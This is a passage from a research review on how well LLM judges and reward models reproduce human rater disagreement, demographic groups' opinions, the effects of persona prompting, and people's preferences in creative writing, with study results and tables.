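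They then inserted one model's reasoning into another model. On one of the three datasets, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The model reading the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance. The reasoning therefore determined which answer the model ranked first, while the model's existing tendencies largely determined how much probability it gave the other answers. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes a model overlook disagreement, but training could still have shaped those tendencies.

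A more direct test varies what reinforcement learning rewards. Lu, Ji and colleagues (*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to judge sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. Their full method first teaches the model to give a label, a reason that mentions why people might disagree, and a confidence level that matches the share of raters who chose that label. Reinforcement learning then rewards good reasons and confidence levels close to the raters' actual shares. The results for Qwen3 on offensiveness show what each step contributes.

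| Training | Accuracy | Distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 |
| Majority labels | 81.7% | 0.196 |
| Majority labels, then reinforcement learning for correct labels | 83.1% | 0.202 |
| Labels, reasons and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 |
| Full method | 83.6% | 0.160 |

Rewarding correct labels raised accuracy but moved the predicted shares slightly further from people's. The distance grew in four of the six combinations of model and task and shrank in the other two. So training for a single right answer doesn't consistently improve or harm a model's ability to predict disagreement. Much of the improvement came from training the model on human shares before any reinforcement learning.

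The skill transferred poorly to other tasks. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 on sarcasm and tested it on offensiveness, the distance improved from 0.269 to 0.228, but the correlation between predicted and human shares worsened from 0.577 to 0.532. The model may have learned mainly to give less extreme percentages.

Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, used another newer reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, in a competition on predicting disagreement. They asked it to predict how people's ratings of sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inferences would be distributed, and came fifth of 15 teams. Averaging ten attempts improved its predictions on all four datasets. They also tried having a judge score the steps in each attempt and select the best-reasoned one, a method that works well in maths. This brought almost no improvement, although at least one of the ten attempts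 was usually much closer to the human ratings than the average. Sound reasoning steps are apparently a poor guide to whether a predicted split is right.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, calls the evidence on reasoning mixed, which still seems fair. None of these newer studies repeats the comparison between matched chat and reasoning models on hate speech or emotion, so the 18% figure may not hold for current models.

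### Emotion labels

Emotion is harder when a model has to choose among many categories. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to label 2,000 Reddit comments, with 27 emotions and "neutral" as the possible labels. Each model labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four settings that control how much its answers vary. For each comment, the researchers compared the model's distribution of labels with the distribution of labels from three to five people. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

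The four models scored between 0.45 and 0.59, while RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on this dataset, scored 0.30. Inoshita and colleagues also tested whether models were uncertain about the same comments as people by correlating the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the human labels. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for RoBERTa.

The models did best on emotions that people express openly. Across comments, their labels for gratitude correlated with people's at 0.59 to 0.76, since phrases like "Thank you so much" state the emotion directly. The correlation for approval was only 0.10 to 0.15, because recognizing it often requires knowing what the writer is replying to. A score for how openly a text's words express each emotion predicted these differences fairly well (a correlation of 0.51).

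The models also missed labels on which people agreed, so the study's title somewhat understates their errors. On comments where all raters chose the same emotion, the models' divergence was still 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four models labelled too many comments as disapproval and too few as neutral. Using human labels to correct such tendencies reduced overall divergence by 12% to 14% for those three, but the correction that worked best for them made Qwen3-8B slightly worse.

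These results may understate what the models can do, since the study relied on repeated sampling, which Ni and colleagues found much less effective than asking for percentages. The models are also small or inexpensive. With only three to five raters per comment, the human distributions are rough estimates, which lowers the correlation that even a perfect model could reach.

### Judges and reward models on divisive replies

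Disagreement also matters when a judge scores chatbot replies to open-ended requests, such as a motto for a social media page. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is mainly about how similar different chatbots' replies are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute its evidence for that similarity in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but they don't examine its separate study of ratings. In the ratings study, 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of replies, and the researchers correlated the average human preference with the preferences of judges and reward models. They also tried a much simpler score, the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to each reply.

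| Scorer | All 500 pairs | 400 most divisive pairs | 325 most divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge of overall quality | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.032 |
| INF-ORM, a reward model | 0.246 | 0.177 | 0.108 |
| Probability according to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.431 | 0.300 | 0.271 |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because when people are split, the average preference is close to zero for every pair, which leaves less for any scorer to predict. But the simple probability score kept more than half of its correlation on the 325 most divisive pairs, so there was still something to predict, and GPT-4o's scores captured almost none of it. GPT-4o is an old model, and the result may not carry over to current judges.

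The larger problem for reward models may be how far apart they score replies. The study found that they often give clearly different scores to replies that people, on average, rate about equally. Training a chatbot on those scores teaches it to prefer one reply over another that people like about as much.

### Flagging contested items for human review

A judge's confidence in its label, or its consistency over repeated runs, is a poor guide to which items people would dispute. Asking the judge what share of people would disagree works better but still misses a lot. On hate speech, the R1 models' predicted variance had an average correlation of about 0.37 with the actual variance in people's labels. If predicted and actual disagreement both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that reviewing the 20% of items with the most predicted disagreement would find only about 36%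 of the 20% that divide people most. Random selection would find 20%. With the correlation of 0.55 achieved by DeBERTa-V3, a smaller model, the figure would be about 47%. A platform that already has several labels for each of thousands of items should therefore consider training a small model to predict disagreement, and perhaps keep the large one for the labels.

Disagreement among several models can also signal disagreement among people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students label texts for 14 political science tasks, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), twice the variance used above. On the tasks where people agreed more, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three students agreed and 0.250 for texts on which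 they split. The difference was nearly the same on the other tasks.

That is a clear signal, but 0.25 is roughly the value when two of 13 models disagree with the rest. Most of the models still agree on many texts that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues call disagreement among models an imperfect proxy and recommend that people also check a random subset. Without such a check, a platform can't tell how many contested items its model judges miss because they agree.

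Other signals are easier to obtain, but researchers have tested them on less charged material. Ruiz and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's ten predictions for an item varied more when they were further from the human ratings. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Gemini 3 reasoned at greater length about items on which people were less certain, with a correlation of 0.50. Those items were questions about how likely a conclusion was, so the same signal may not work for insults or hate speech.

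Reviewers who receive the flagged items should first check whether unclear instructions caused the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's α), and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. If people still disagree when the instructions are clear, a single reviewer only adds one more opinion, so the platform needs several reviewers, and the outcome will depend on whom it chooses.

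## Whose opinions a judge reproduces

A platform can choose its human reviewers, but a language model judge has leanings that nobody chose. Suppose 30% of one group and 60% of another call a comment offensive. A judge that predicts 40% is off by 10 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. Only a prediction of 45% is equally close to both, and a judge would find the midpoint on every comment only by luck. Its answers will usually be closer to some groups' opinions than to others', even when the prompt mentions no group.

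A common remedy is persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person of a given gender, age, race or education. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether models lean toward some groups' opinions and whether persona prompting corrects this. It covered 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated on five-point scales: tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. The raters had reported their gender, age, race and education, so the study could compare each model with, for example, Black raters or raters with a college degree.

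### Measuring the distance to a group

Instead of asking each model for a single rating, Occhipinti and colleagues read off the probability it gave to each of the five options. They compared these probabilities with the shares of a group's raters who chose each option, using the earth mover's distance. This measure treats the two distributions as piles of earth and calculates the work needed to turn one into the other, which is the amount moved times the number of steps. Mistaking "not offensive at all" for the next option costs a quarter as much as mistaking it for "very offensive". The Jensen–Shannon divergence would treat the two mistakes alike. For a scale with $K$ options, the distance and the similarity score $s$ are

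$$\text{EMD}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big|P_k-Q_k\big|,\qquad s=1-\frac{\text{EMD}}{K-1}$$

Here $P_k$ is the model's total probability for options 1 to $k$, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's raters who chose one of those options. The score ranges from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one end of the scale and all the raters chose the other, to 1, when the two distributions are identical.

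One Reddit comment in the data contains swearing and mocks politicians for telling women what they can do with their bodies. Four men rated it, and so did Llama 3.1 70B when prompted to answer as a man.

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Men, running total | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
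| Llama, running total | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 |

The gaps add up to a distance of 0.35, so the similarity is 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91.

Four women also rated the comment. Two chose "not offensive at all", one the middle option and one "very offensive". Their average rating is the same as the men's, so comparing averages would miss the difference between the groups. When Llama answered as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which gives a distance of 1.30 and a similarity of 0.67. Without a persona, the same formula gives a similarity of 0.76 for the men and 0.64 for the women. The persona therefore raised the similarity for both groups on this comment, but far more for the men.

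### The default when the prompt names no group

The 23 models include 11 pairs that differ only in training. Each pair has a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Models used as judges are usually instruction-tuned.

Without a persona, the models matched White raters better than Black raters. The average gap in similarity was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. On average across the three tasks, every model was also closer to college-educated raters than to those with a high-school education. The models matched men and women about equally, with average gaps below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most tuned models were closest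 to the youngest.

The direction of the racial gap is more certain than its size. Most texts had more White raters than Black raters, which makes the distribution of White ratings broader and easier to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one random rating per group for each text, the gaps for base models shrank a lot and a few reversed. The racial gaps for tuned models also shrank, but every tuned model remained closer to White raters. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Schäfer and colleagues, which likewise found that two proprietary models were furthest from Black raters and found no difference by gender.

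The defaults are weaker on offensiveness, the task where they might matter most. For the 12 tuned models, the average gap between White and Black raters fell to 0.023, and three models were no closer to White raters than to Black raters. Nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less, so a moderation team shouldn't assume that its judge's ratings match graduates' most closely.

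The evidence of a geographical default is thinner. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that young men from sub-Saharan Africa were usually the raters that four small models resembled least, but the differences were small and the raters all came from one dataset. A later section covers national and local cultures.

### What persona prompts change

Adding a persona moved 10 of the 11 base models closer to the group the persona named. Among the 12 tuned models, it helped five, left two unchanged and hurt five, so the average effect was close to zero.

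That average combines opposite effects on different groups. Personas moved tuned models closer to White raters, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and further from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.033 on average. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as a shift from minority towards majority groups, a description that fits the results for race better than those for education.

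Most of the harm occurred on offensiveness. The loss was 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 each for Asian raters and for women, and 0.087 for Black women, the largest in the study. Only Black raters had a clear loss on intimacy (0.018), and no minority group had a loss on politeness.

To find out why, the researchers measured how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, then compared that with how far the persona moved the models' ratings. The figures below are for offensiveness, rated from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive).

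| Group | Actual difference from all raters | Shift in tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as raters overall did, yet the "woman" persona raised tuned models' ratings by 0.039. For Black raters, the persona shifted ratings in the right direction but by about 50% too much. The models apparently overestimate how much offence these groups take, which Occhipinti and colleagues call a stereotype.

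Exaggeration can't fully explain the loss of similarity for Black raters, though. A judge that started at the average of all raters, 0.052 too low, and moved up by 0.080 would end 0.028 too high, which is closer to Black raters' average. Many tuned models probably overrated the comments' offensiveness even before the persona raised their ratings. Consistent with this, the more a persona raised offensiveness ratings, the more similarity fell (r = −0.93).

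Before personas were added, the models rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 against the human 0.58, so raising their ratings mostly helped. But only five of 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A persona seems largely to raise or lower ratings overall, which helps when the model's ratings were too low or too high to begin with.

Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as the likely source of personas' uneven effects, since personas helped base models with every group. But base models overestimated how offensive the comments were, and nearly every persona lowered their ratings, so personas may have corrected that general error rather than helped the models reflect each group's views. Without a persona, tuned models' ratings were also 0.077 closer to people's than base models' ratings were, more than five times the average gain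 that personas gave base models (0.014). Larger models matched people better too, but size had no relation to whether a persona helped. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may respond differently.

The wording of a persona matters, but a format that works for opinion surveys may be a poor choice for a judge. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct instructions such as "You are a Hispanic woman" with interview transcripts, and explicit labels with names such as "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and names led to fewer stereotypes in self-descriptions and a better match with people's survey answers. When Occhipinti and colleagues tried an interview format for rating texts, it lowered tuned models' similarity by a further 0.020 on average, and the persona effect became negative for all 16 groups.

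Describing the rater in more detail doesn't reliably help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on every combination of the rater attributes recorded in five datasets. Agreement with people usually peaked with one to three attributes, and the full set was never best. On toxicity, for instance, Mistral's κ rose from 0.276 without a persona to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation.

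The toxicity data has eight attributes, which allow 92 descriptions using one to three of them but only one using all eight, so the best of the shorter descriptions would tend to win by chance. The comparison with no persona is more convincing, because using no persona is also a single option. On politeness, four of the five models did best without a persona, and adding race alone cut Llama's κ from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, three of the five did best without one, though adding the rater's race raised Qwen's κ from 0.205 to 0.256. Results on emotion were even more mixed, with age improving Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points while every persona made Gemma and DeepSeek worse.

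### Why demographics predict individual raters poorly

A persona could work well for individual raters only if people with the same background rated texts alike. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity in three datasets. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Pairs of raters agreed on 63% to 71% of labels overall, and sharing an attribute raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points.

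A person's past ratings predict their judgments much better than their demographics do. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on five datasets with ratings from 2,614 people. One version of the model received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third instead received an ID number that linked each person's ratings. When the model predicted how raters it had seen in training would judge new texts, demographics helped a little and the ID number helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID number brought almost no improvement.

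The model then had to predict the ratings of people who were not in its training data. The rater's number was useless for this, as expected, but demographics barely helped either. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier improvement mainly to raters whose combination of attributes was unique. If only one rater is a Black woman aged 60 to 69 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as a number does, and the model can learn her habits. When many raters shared a description, it did not consistently improve the predictions, so the model had learned little about how people's backgrounds affect their ratings.

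Demographics can still matter when labels are averaged. Wang and colleagues split a person's label into a baseline for the text, a shift associated with the person's background, and a remainder specific to that person. Averaging the labels of $n$ people reduces the variance of the remainder from $\sigma^2$ for one person to $\sigma^2/n$, but leaves any shift the people share unchanged. A demographic effect too small to see in single labels can therefore show up in the average.

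Their results fit this account. Across nine prompted models, adding demographics raised accuracy on individual offensiveness labels (averaged over the two classes) only from 0.587 to 0.589. The squared error in the predicted share of a group that found a text offensive fell from 0.263 to 0.230, and the same error for the whole pool of raters fell from 0.191 to 0.132.

Some of this improvement probably doesn't come from knowledge of the groups. Without demographics, a model gets the same prompt for every rater of a text, so its yes-or-no answers are likely to be nearly unanimous. Any detail that makes the answers vary can bring their average closer to that of a divided public. Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly how a broad public would see each text. Without demographics, the models predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object for 37% of texts, but this was true for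 17%. Mentioning a rater's background lowered the predicted share of such texts to about 26%, even though the question didn't concern that rater. The mention of a background may have served as a cue that people differ.

### Estimating a group's average

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that a model can estimate a group's opinion, such as the percentage of women who would call a comment toxic, without having to imitate a person. This is easier because the model needs to get only one number right rather than reproduce the variety of opinions within the group. A human rater asked the same question also has to guess, so the researchers score both people and models by the squared error of their estimates.

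If $k$ people or $k$ runs of a model each give an estimate, the expected squared error of their average is

$$\text{MSE}=\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias, or average error. $V$ is the variance of single estimates around that bias, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between different estimators' errors. Collecting more estimates reduces only the last term.

The formula also covers the usual method of asking group members for their own opinions. Randomly chosen members are an unbiased sample of their group, but each answers only yes or no, so $V$ is large. If 60% of women call a comment toxic, one woman's label has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average of six women's labels has one of 0.04. A model whose estimate is always 20 percentage points too high also has a squared error of 0.04, so it is as accurate as the average of six women's labels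 despite its large bias.

Amin and colleagues asked people and a range of models to estimate what percentage of women, men and non-binary people would call each of 120 online comments toxic. About 54 other women and 54 other men had already given their own ratings of each comment, and the researchers added ratings from about 15 non-binary people per comment. A single estimate from each of three GPT models had a lower error than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

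The human estimators tended to underestimate how many people would object. Their errors were larger when they judged another group, especially when women predicted men's answers. Amin and colleagues suggest that two errors reinforce each other. An older person guessing how young people will take a slang word may think of a few unrepresentative young people and also misread the word by the norms of an older generation. Two 10-point errors in the same direction add up to 20 points, which makes the squared error four times that of either alone. Models may avoid this because gaps in their training data and distortions from later training have separate causes. The researchers call their direct evidence for that explanation soft, but the models' lower errors don't depend on it.

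Amin and colleagues expect models to do better than people when the group is broad, when there is money for only a few labels, or when the available raters come from outside the group. They expect people to do better when the group is narrow and cohesive, or so rare that a model has little to go on besides stereotypes. On DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, all 16 models tested became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Generation Z to its less educated men, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the drop. They add that in high-stakes decisions, the people affected may have a right to be asked even if a model could predict their answers.

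### Where the two sets of findings meet

These results don't necessarily contradict the failures of persona prompting, because the studies make different comparisons. Occhipinti and colleagues compare a model with a persona to the same model without one, while Amin and colleagues compare a model to a few human raters. A model can outperform three raters and still do worse when told to answer as a Black woman than when given no persona. The tasks also differ, since the first study has the model rate a text in character and the second asks it for a statistic. Ni and colleagues also found that models predicted disagreement better when asked directly for percentages than when sampled repeatedly.

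A low error on a group's average doesn't prove that a model can predict how that group differs from others. If women and men mostly agree, the same guess can predict both well. Amin and colleagues tested this by correlating the predicted difference between two groups on each comment with the actual difference. For women and men, the correlation was 0.343 for GPT-5.1 and 0.265 for people judging their own group, a gap that could be due to chance. For men and non-binary people, the human estimators reached 0.312, while several models, including DeepSeek-R1 32B and Qwen3 32B, stayed below 0.1. Only GPT-5.1 with little or moderate reasoning came close to the human estimators. Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people, who rated the comments almost alike.

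The studies largely agree that models estimate a group's average opinion well when the group resembles the general public, but are less able to estimate how a less common group differs from it. Amin and colleagues found larger errors for Black than for White raters on DICES, which is the same direction as the default that Occhipinti and colleagues measured.

It is unclear whether a model should reason before answering. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often increased the bias, because models began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. On a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% did. Wang and colleagues got better results by having models consider how a text might affect someone with the rater's background. But even the best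 set-up they tested beat chance by less than four percentage points at identifying which texts a group would judge unusually.

A developer with a small budget who wants the views of a broad group does better to ask a model what percentage of the group would object to a comment than to have it answer as a member. For a smaller group, the model is least reliable on the comments where the group differs from everyone else, and those comments are the reason to ask about the group separately. Raters from the group still need to label those comments, and their labels can also help correct the model's estimates, as a later section explains.

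## Judging stories, humour and other creative work

Most readers may clearly prefer one of two short stories even when both are grammatical, follow the same prompt and are about the same length. A judge that reliably picks a good text over a faulty one may only be detecting the faults. To find out whether it recognises good writing, researchers have to test it on pairs of texts with no obvious faults.

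### When grammar, facts and length are equal

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 such pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, for *Beyond Correctness*. Two creative writing instructors drafted the tasks, which ranged from poems and scripts to advertisements and cover letters. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the task. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

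Fourteen LLM judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Seven reward models averaged 58.2%, but their lead comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other six average about 54.5%, close to the judges' average. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B writes out its reasoning before it scores, and Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models need this step. But two other reward models that also reason first scored only 50% to 63%. Among the LLM judges, those that reason did no better than the rest.

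The individual models don't appear to be guessing, even though their average score is near 50%. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would rarely produce a score more than three points away from 50%. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% on the English pairs, while Qwen-3-235B scored 46.4%. On the Chinese pairs, OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0%. A judge that reliably scores below 50% consistently favours qualities that the annotators marked down.

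Results also varied widely by genre. In English, o3 agreed with the annotators on 72.0% of poetry pairs and 21.7% of script pairs. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so o3's exact scores are imprecise. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, which suggests that the models share a preference that the annotators didn't have. However, all the judges saw the same script pairs, so a few unusual ones could have misled them all.

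Ying and colleagues don't report how often another person would pick the preferred text, so it is unclear how far the judges fall short of a human reader. They also controlled for length only loosely. In English, the preferred texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected texts, so some pairs must have differed considerably in length.

Newer models do only slightly better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) included 263 of these pairs in a wider benchmark, LongJudgeBench. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Eight judge set-ups, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, scored between 51% and 64%, with a mean of 57.7%. Adding a rubric left the mean almost unchanged, at 57.8%.

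Swapping the order of the two texts often reversed the verdict. When this happens, the judge is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as 50%. The last column below gives the score without these pairs, assuming that the judges always picked one of the two texts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs with contradictory verdicts | Accuracy on the other pairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
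| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts mostly depended on the order of the texts, but when it chose the same text in both orders, it was right about 72% of the time. That estimate is based on only about 100 pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than chance, so consistency alone is a poor reason to trust a judge of creative writing. Discarding verdicts that change with the order is still an easy precaution, although with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it would leave most pairs undecided.

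### What a program can check and a criterion can state

A judge may fail on these pairs because its instructions leave out something readers care about, or because nobody could put that quality into words. In the Stanford-led study *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far written criteria can capture people's preferences.

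The CreativePreferences dataset consists of choices that people had already made in the course of their work or leisure, not ratings from hired raters. It covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgments, mostly votes and other counts of engagement. The 42 tasks come from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. In some, a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each text, as when a conference accepts a paper. In others, experts pick a few winners, such as the year's best very short stories, or a crowd votes, as on Reddit. A model has to predict from the text which ones people chose.

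For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors:

1. The program model uses only properties that a computer program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
2. The criteria model adds written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". An LLM judge scores each text on each criterion.
3. The full model is Llama 3.1 8B trained on the texts themselves and on people's choices, in most cases with the criterion scores as extra input.

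The criteria model's lead over the program model shows how much is gained from criteria that people can state but a program can't check. The full model does better still, and this further gain shows how much a model can learn from the choices beyond what the criteria capture.

Spangher and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a model ranks a random text that people chose above a random text that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

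$$\text{share in words}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

For upvotes on Reddit stories, this is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. The table shows each model's AUC on some of the tasks.

| What people chose | Program model | Criteria model | Full model | Share in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with many upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Jokes with many upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
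| Staff picks in a comedy hashtag game | 0.569 | 0.703 | 0.732 | 88% |
| Very short stories on a year's-best list | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | all |
| Highly cited papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Accepted answers to coding questions | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |

Averaged by field, the share that the criteria capture is at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. It is between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review, with peer review lowest. Individual tasks vary more, and the criteria miss up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Even in mathematics, correctness doesn't decide which answer people accept. Programs that checked correctness scored at most 0.55 on that task, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument scored about 0.65.

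A judge can have a high share and still predict people's choices poorly. On the year's-best list, the criteria capture everything the full model could learn, but an AUC of 0.605 is not far above guessing, so neither model could predict the editor's picks well from the text.

### Estimating the value of criteria that nobody found

The full model could be ahead only because the search missed some good criteria. Spangher and colleagues ran four automatic search methods, one of which shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks it what distinguishes the winners. They repeated the search in rounds and estimated what further rounds would add, with a method biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet found. If nearly every animal in the latest catch belongs to a known species, few unknown species probably remain.

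Let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and $G$ the improvement in AUC from that round. The value still to be found is then at most about

$$G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round added 0.01 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching could add about 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.007. This estimate assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria early. A rare but important criterion would violate this assumption, so Spangher and colleagues also calculated how valuable such a criterion would have to be to close the gap. They tested the estimate by cutting their searches short at 30 points and measuring what the next round added. The gain never exceeded the estimate.

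For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. The estimated limit is 0.668, so more criteria of the same kind would hardly help. A better judge would hardly help either, since extrapolating to an ideal one added at most 0.031 on any task. But Spangher and colleagues could estimate the possible gain from undiscovered criteria on only ten tasks, and it exceeds 0.05 on five. In the hashtag game it is 0.101, much more than the gap of 0.029 between the criteria model and the full model, so a longer search might find criteria for everything the full model learned there.

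The opposite problem is that the full model may learn signals unrelated to quality. For instance, if horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, a model may learn to favour the first person. Spangher and colleagues looked for such signals and removed their effect. On story upvotes, this lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74, which would raise the share captured in words from 57% to about 70%.

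With this strict correction, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria model on only three of the 13 tasks Spangher and colleagues tested. They argue that the correction also removes real quality, because a longer story may also be a better one, and that the other ten results are therefore inconclusive about the gap. That is reasonable, but it means there is less support for a gap in every field than the averages suggest. The evidence is strongest for the three tasks where the gap remained, which include story upvotes and paper citations.

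### Why jokes did better than stories

Criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in joke upvotes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The two strongest criteria were whether a joke is likely to spread and whether it misleads the listener before a reveal. A comedy teacher could explain misdirection, but judging whether a joke is likely to spread is close to predicting the votes. A language model that has read many popular jokes may do this well without being able to explain why they are popular.

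The 85% therefore shows that a short instruction can draw on what a model already knows about jokes, but not that anyone can explain what makes a joke funny. This may not matter to a developer who only needs scores. The result also concerns the combined votes of a large crowd, which are a much easier target than the ratings used to test GPT-5 on funny acronyms, described earlier, because those came from three people who barely agreed with one another.

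### What the criteria miss

To see what the full model had learned, two annotators described 50 texts per task that it rated highly but the criteria model didn't. Many were especially clear or contained a twist. About one in five stood out from other texts, mostly because they were novel. Novelty is hard to judge from a text alone, since it depends on what other people have written. The full model was trained on thousands of texts from the same source, whereas the LLM judge scored each text against a fixed description.

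Clarity and twists are harder to explain. The annotators could name both qualities, so a criterion can at least mention them. Spangher and colleagues argue that people struggle to describe such qualities in more detail, which makes them hard for a language model to detect. Part of the gap may then be a weakness of current judges rather than a limit on what words can express, although the small gain that Spangher and colleagues estimated for an ideal judge is evidence against this.

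The gap also depended on who made the choice. Criteria captured the most when experts picked a few winners and the least when crowds voted. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved (ρ = 0.46). This fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups share norms that members learn by taking part and that change too often for anyone to write down.

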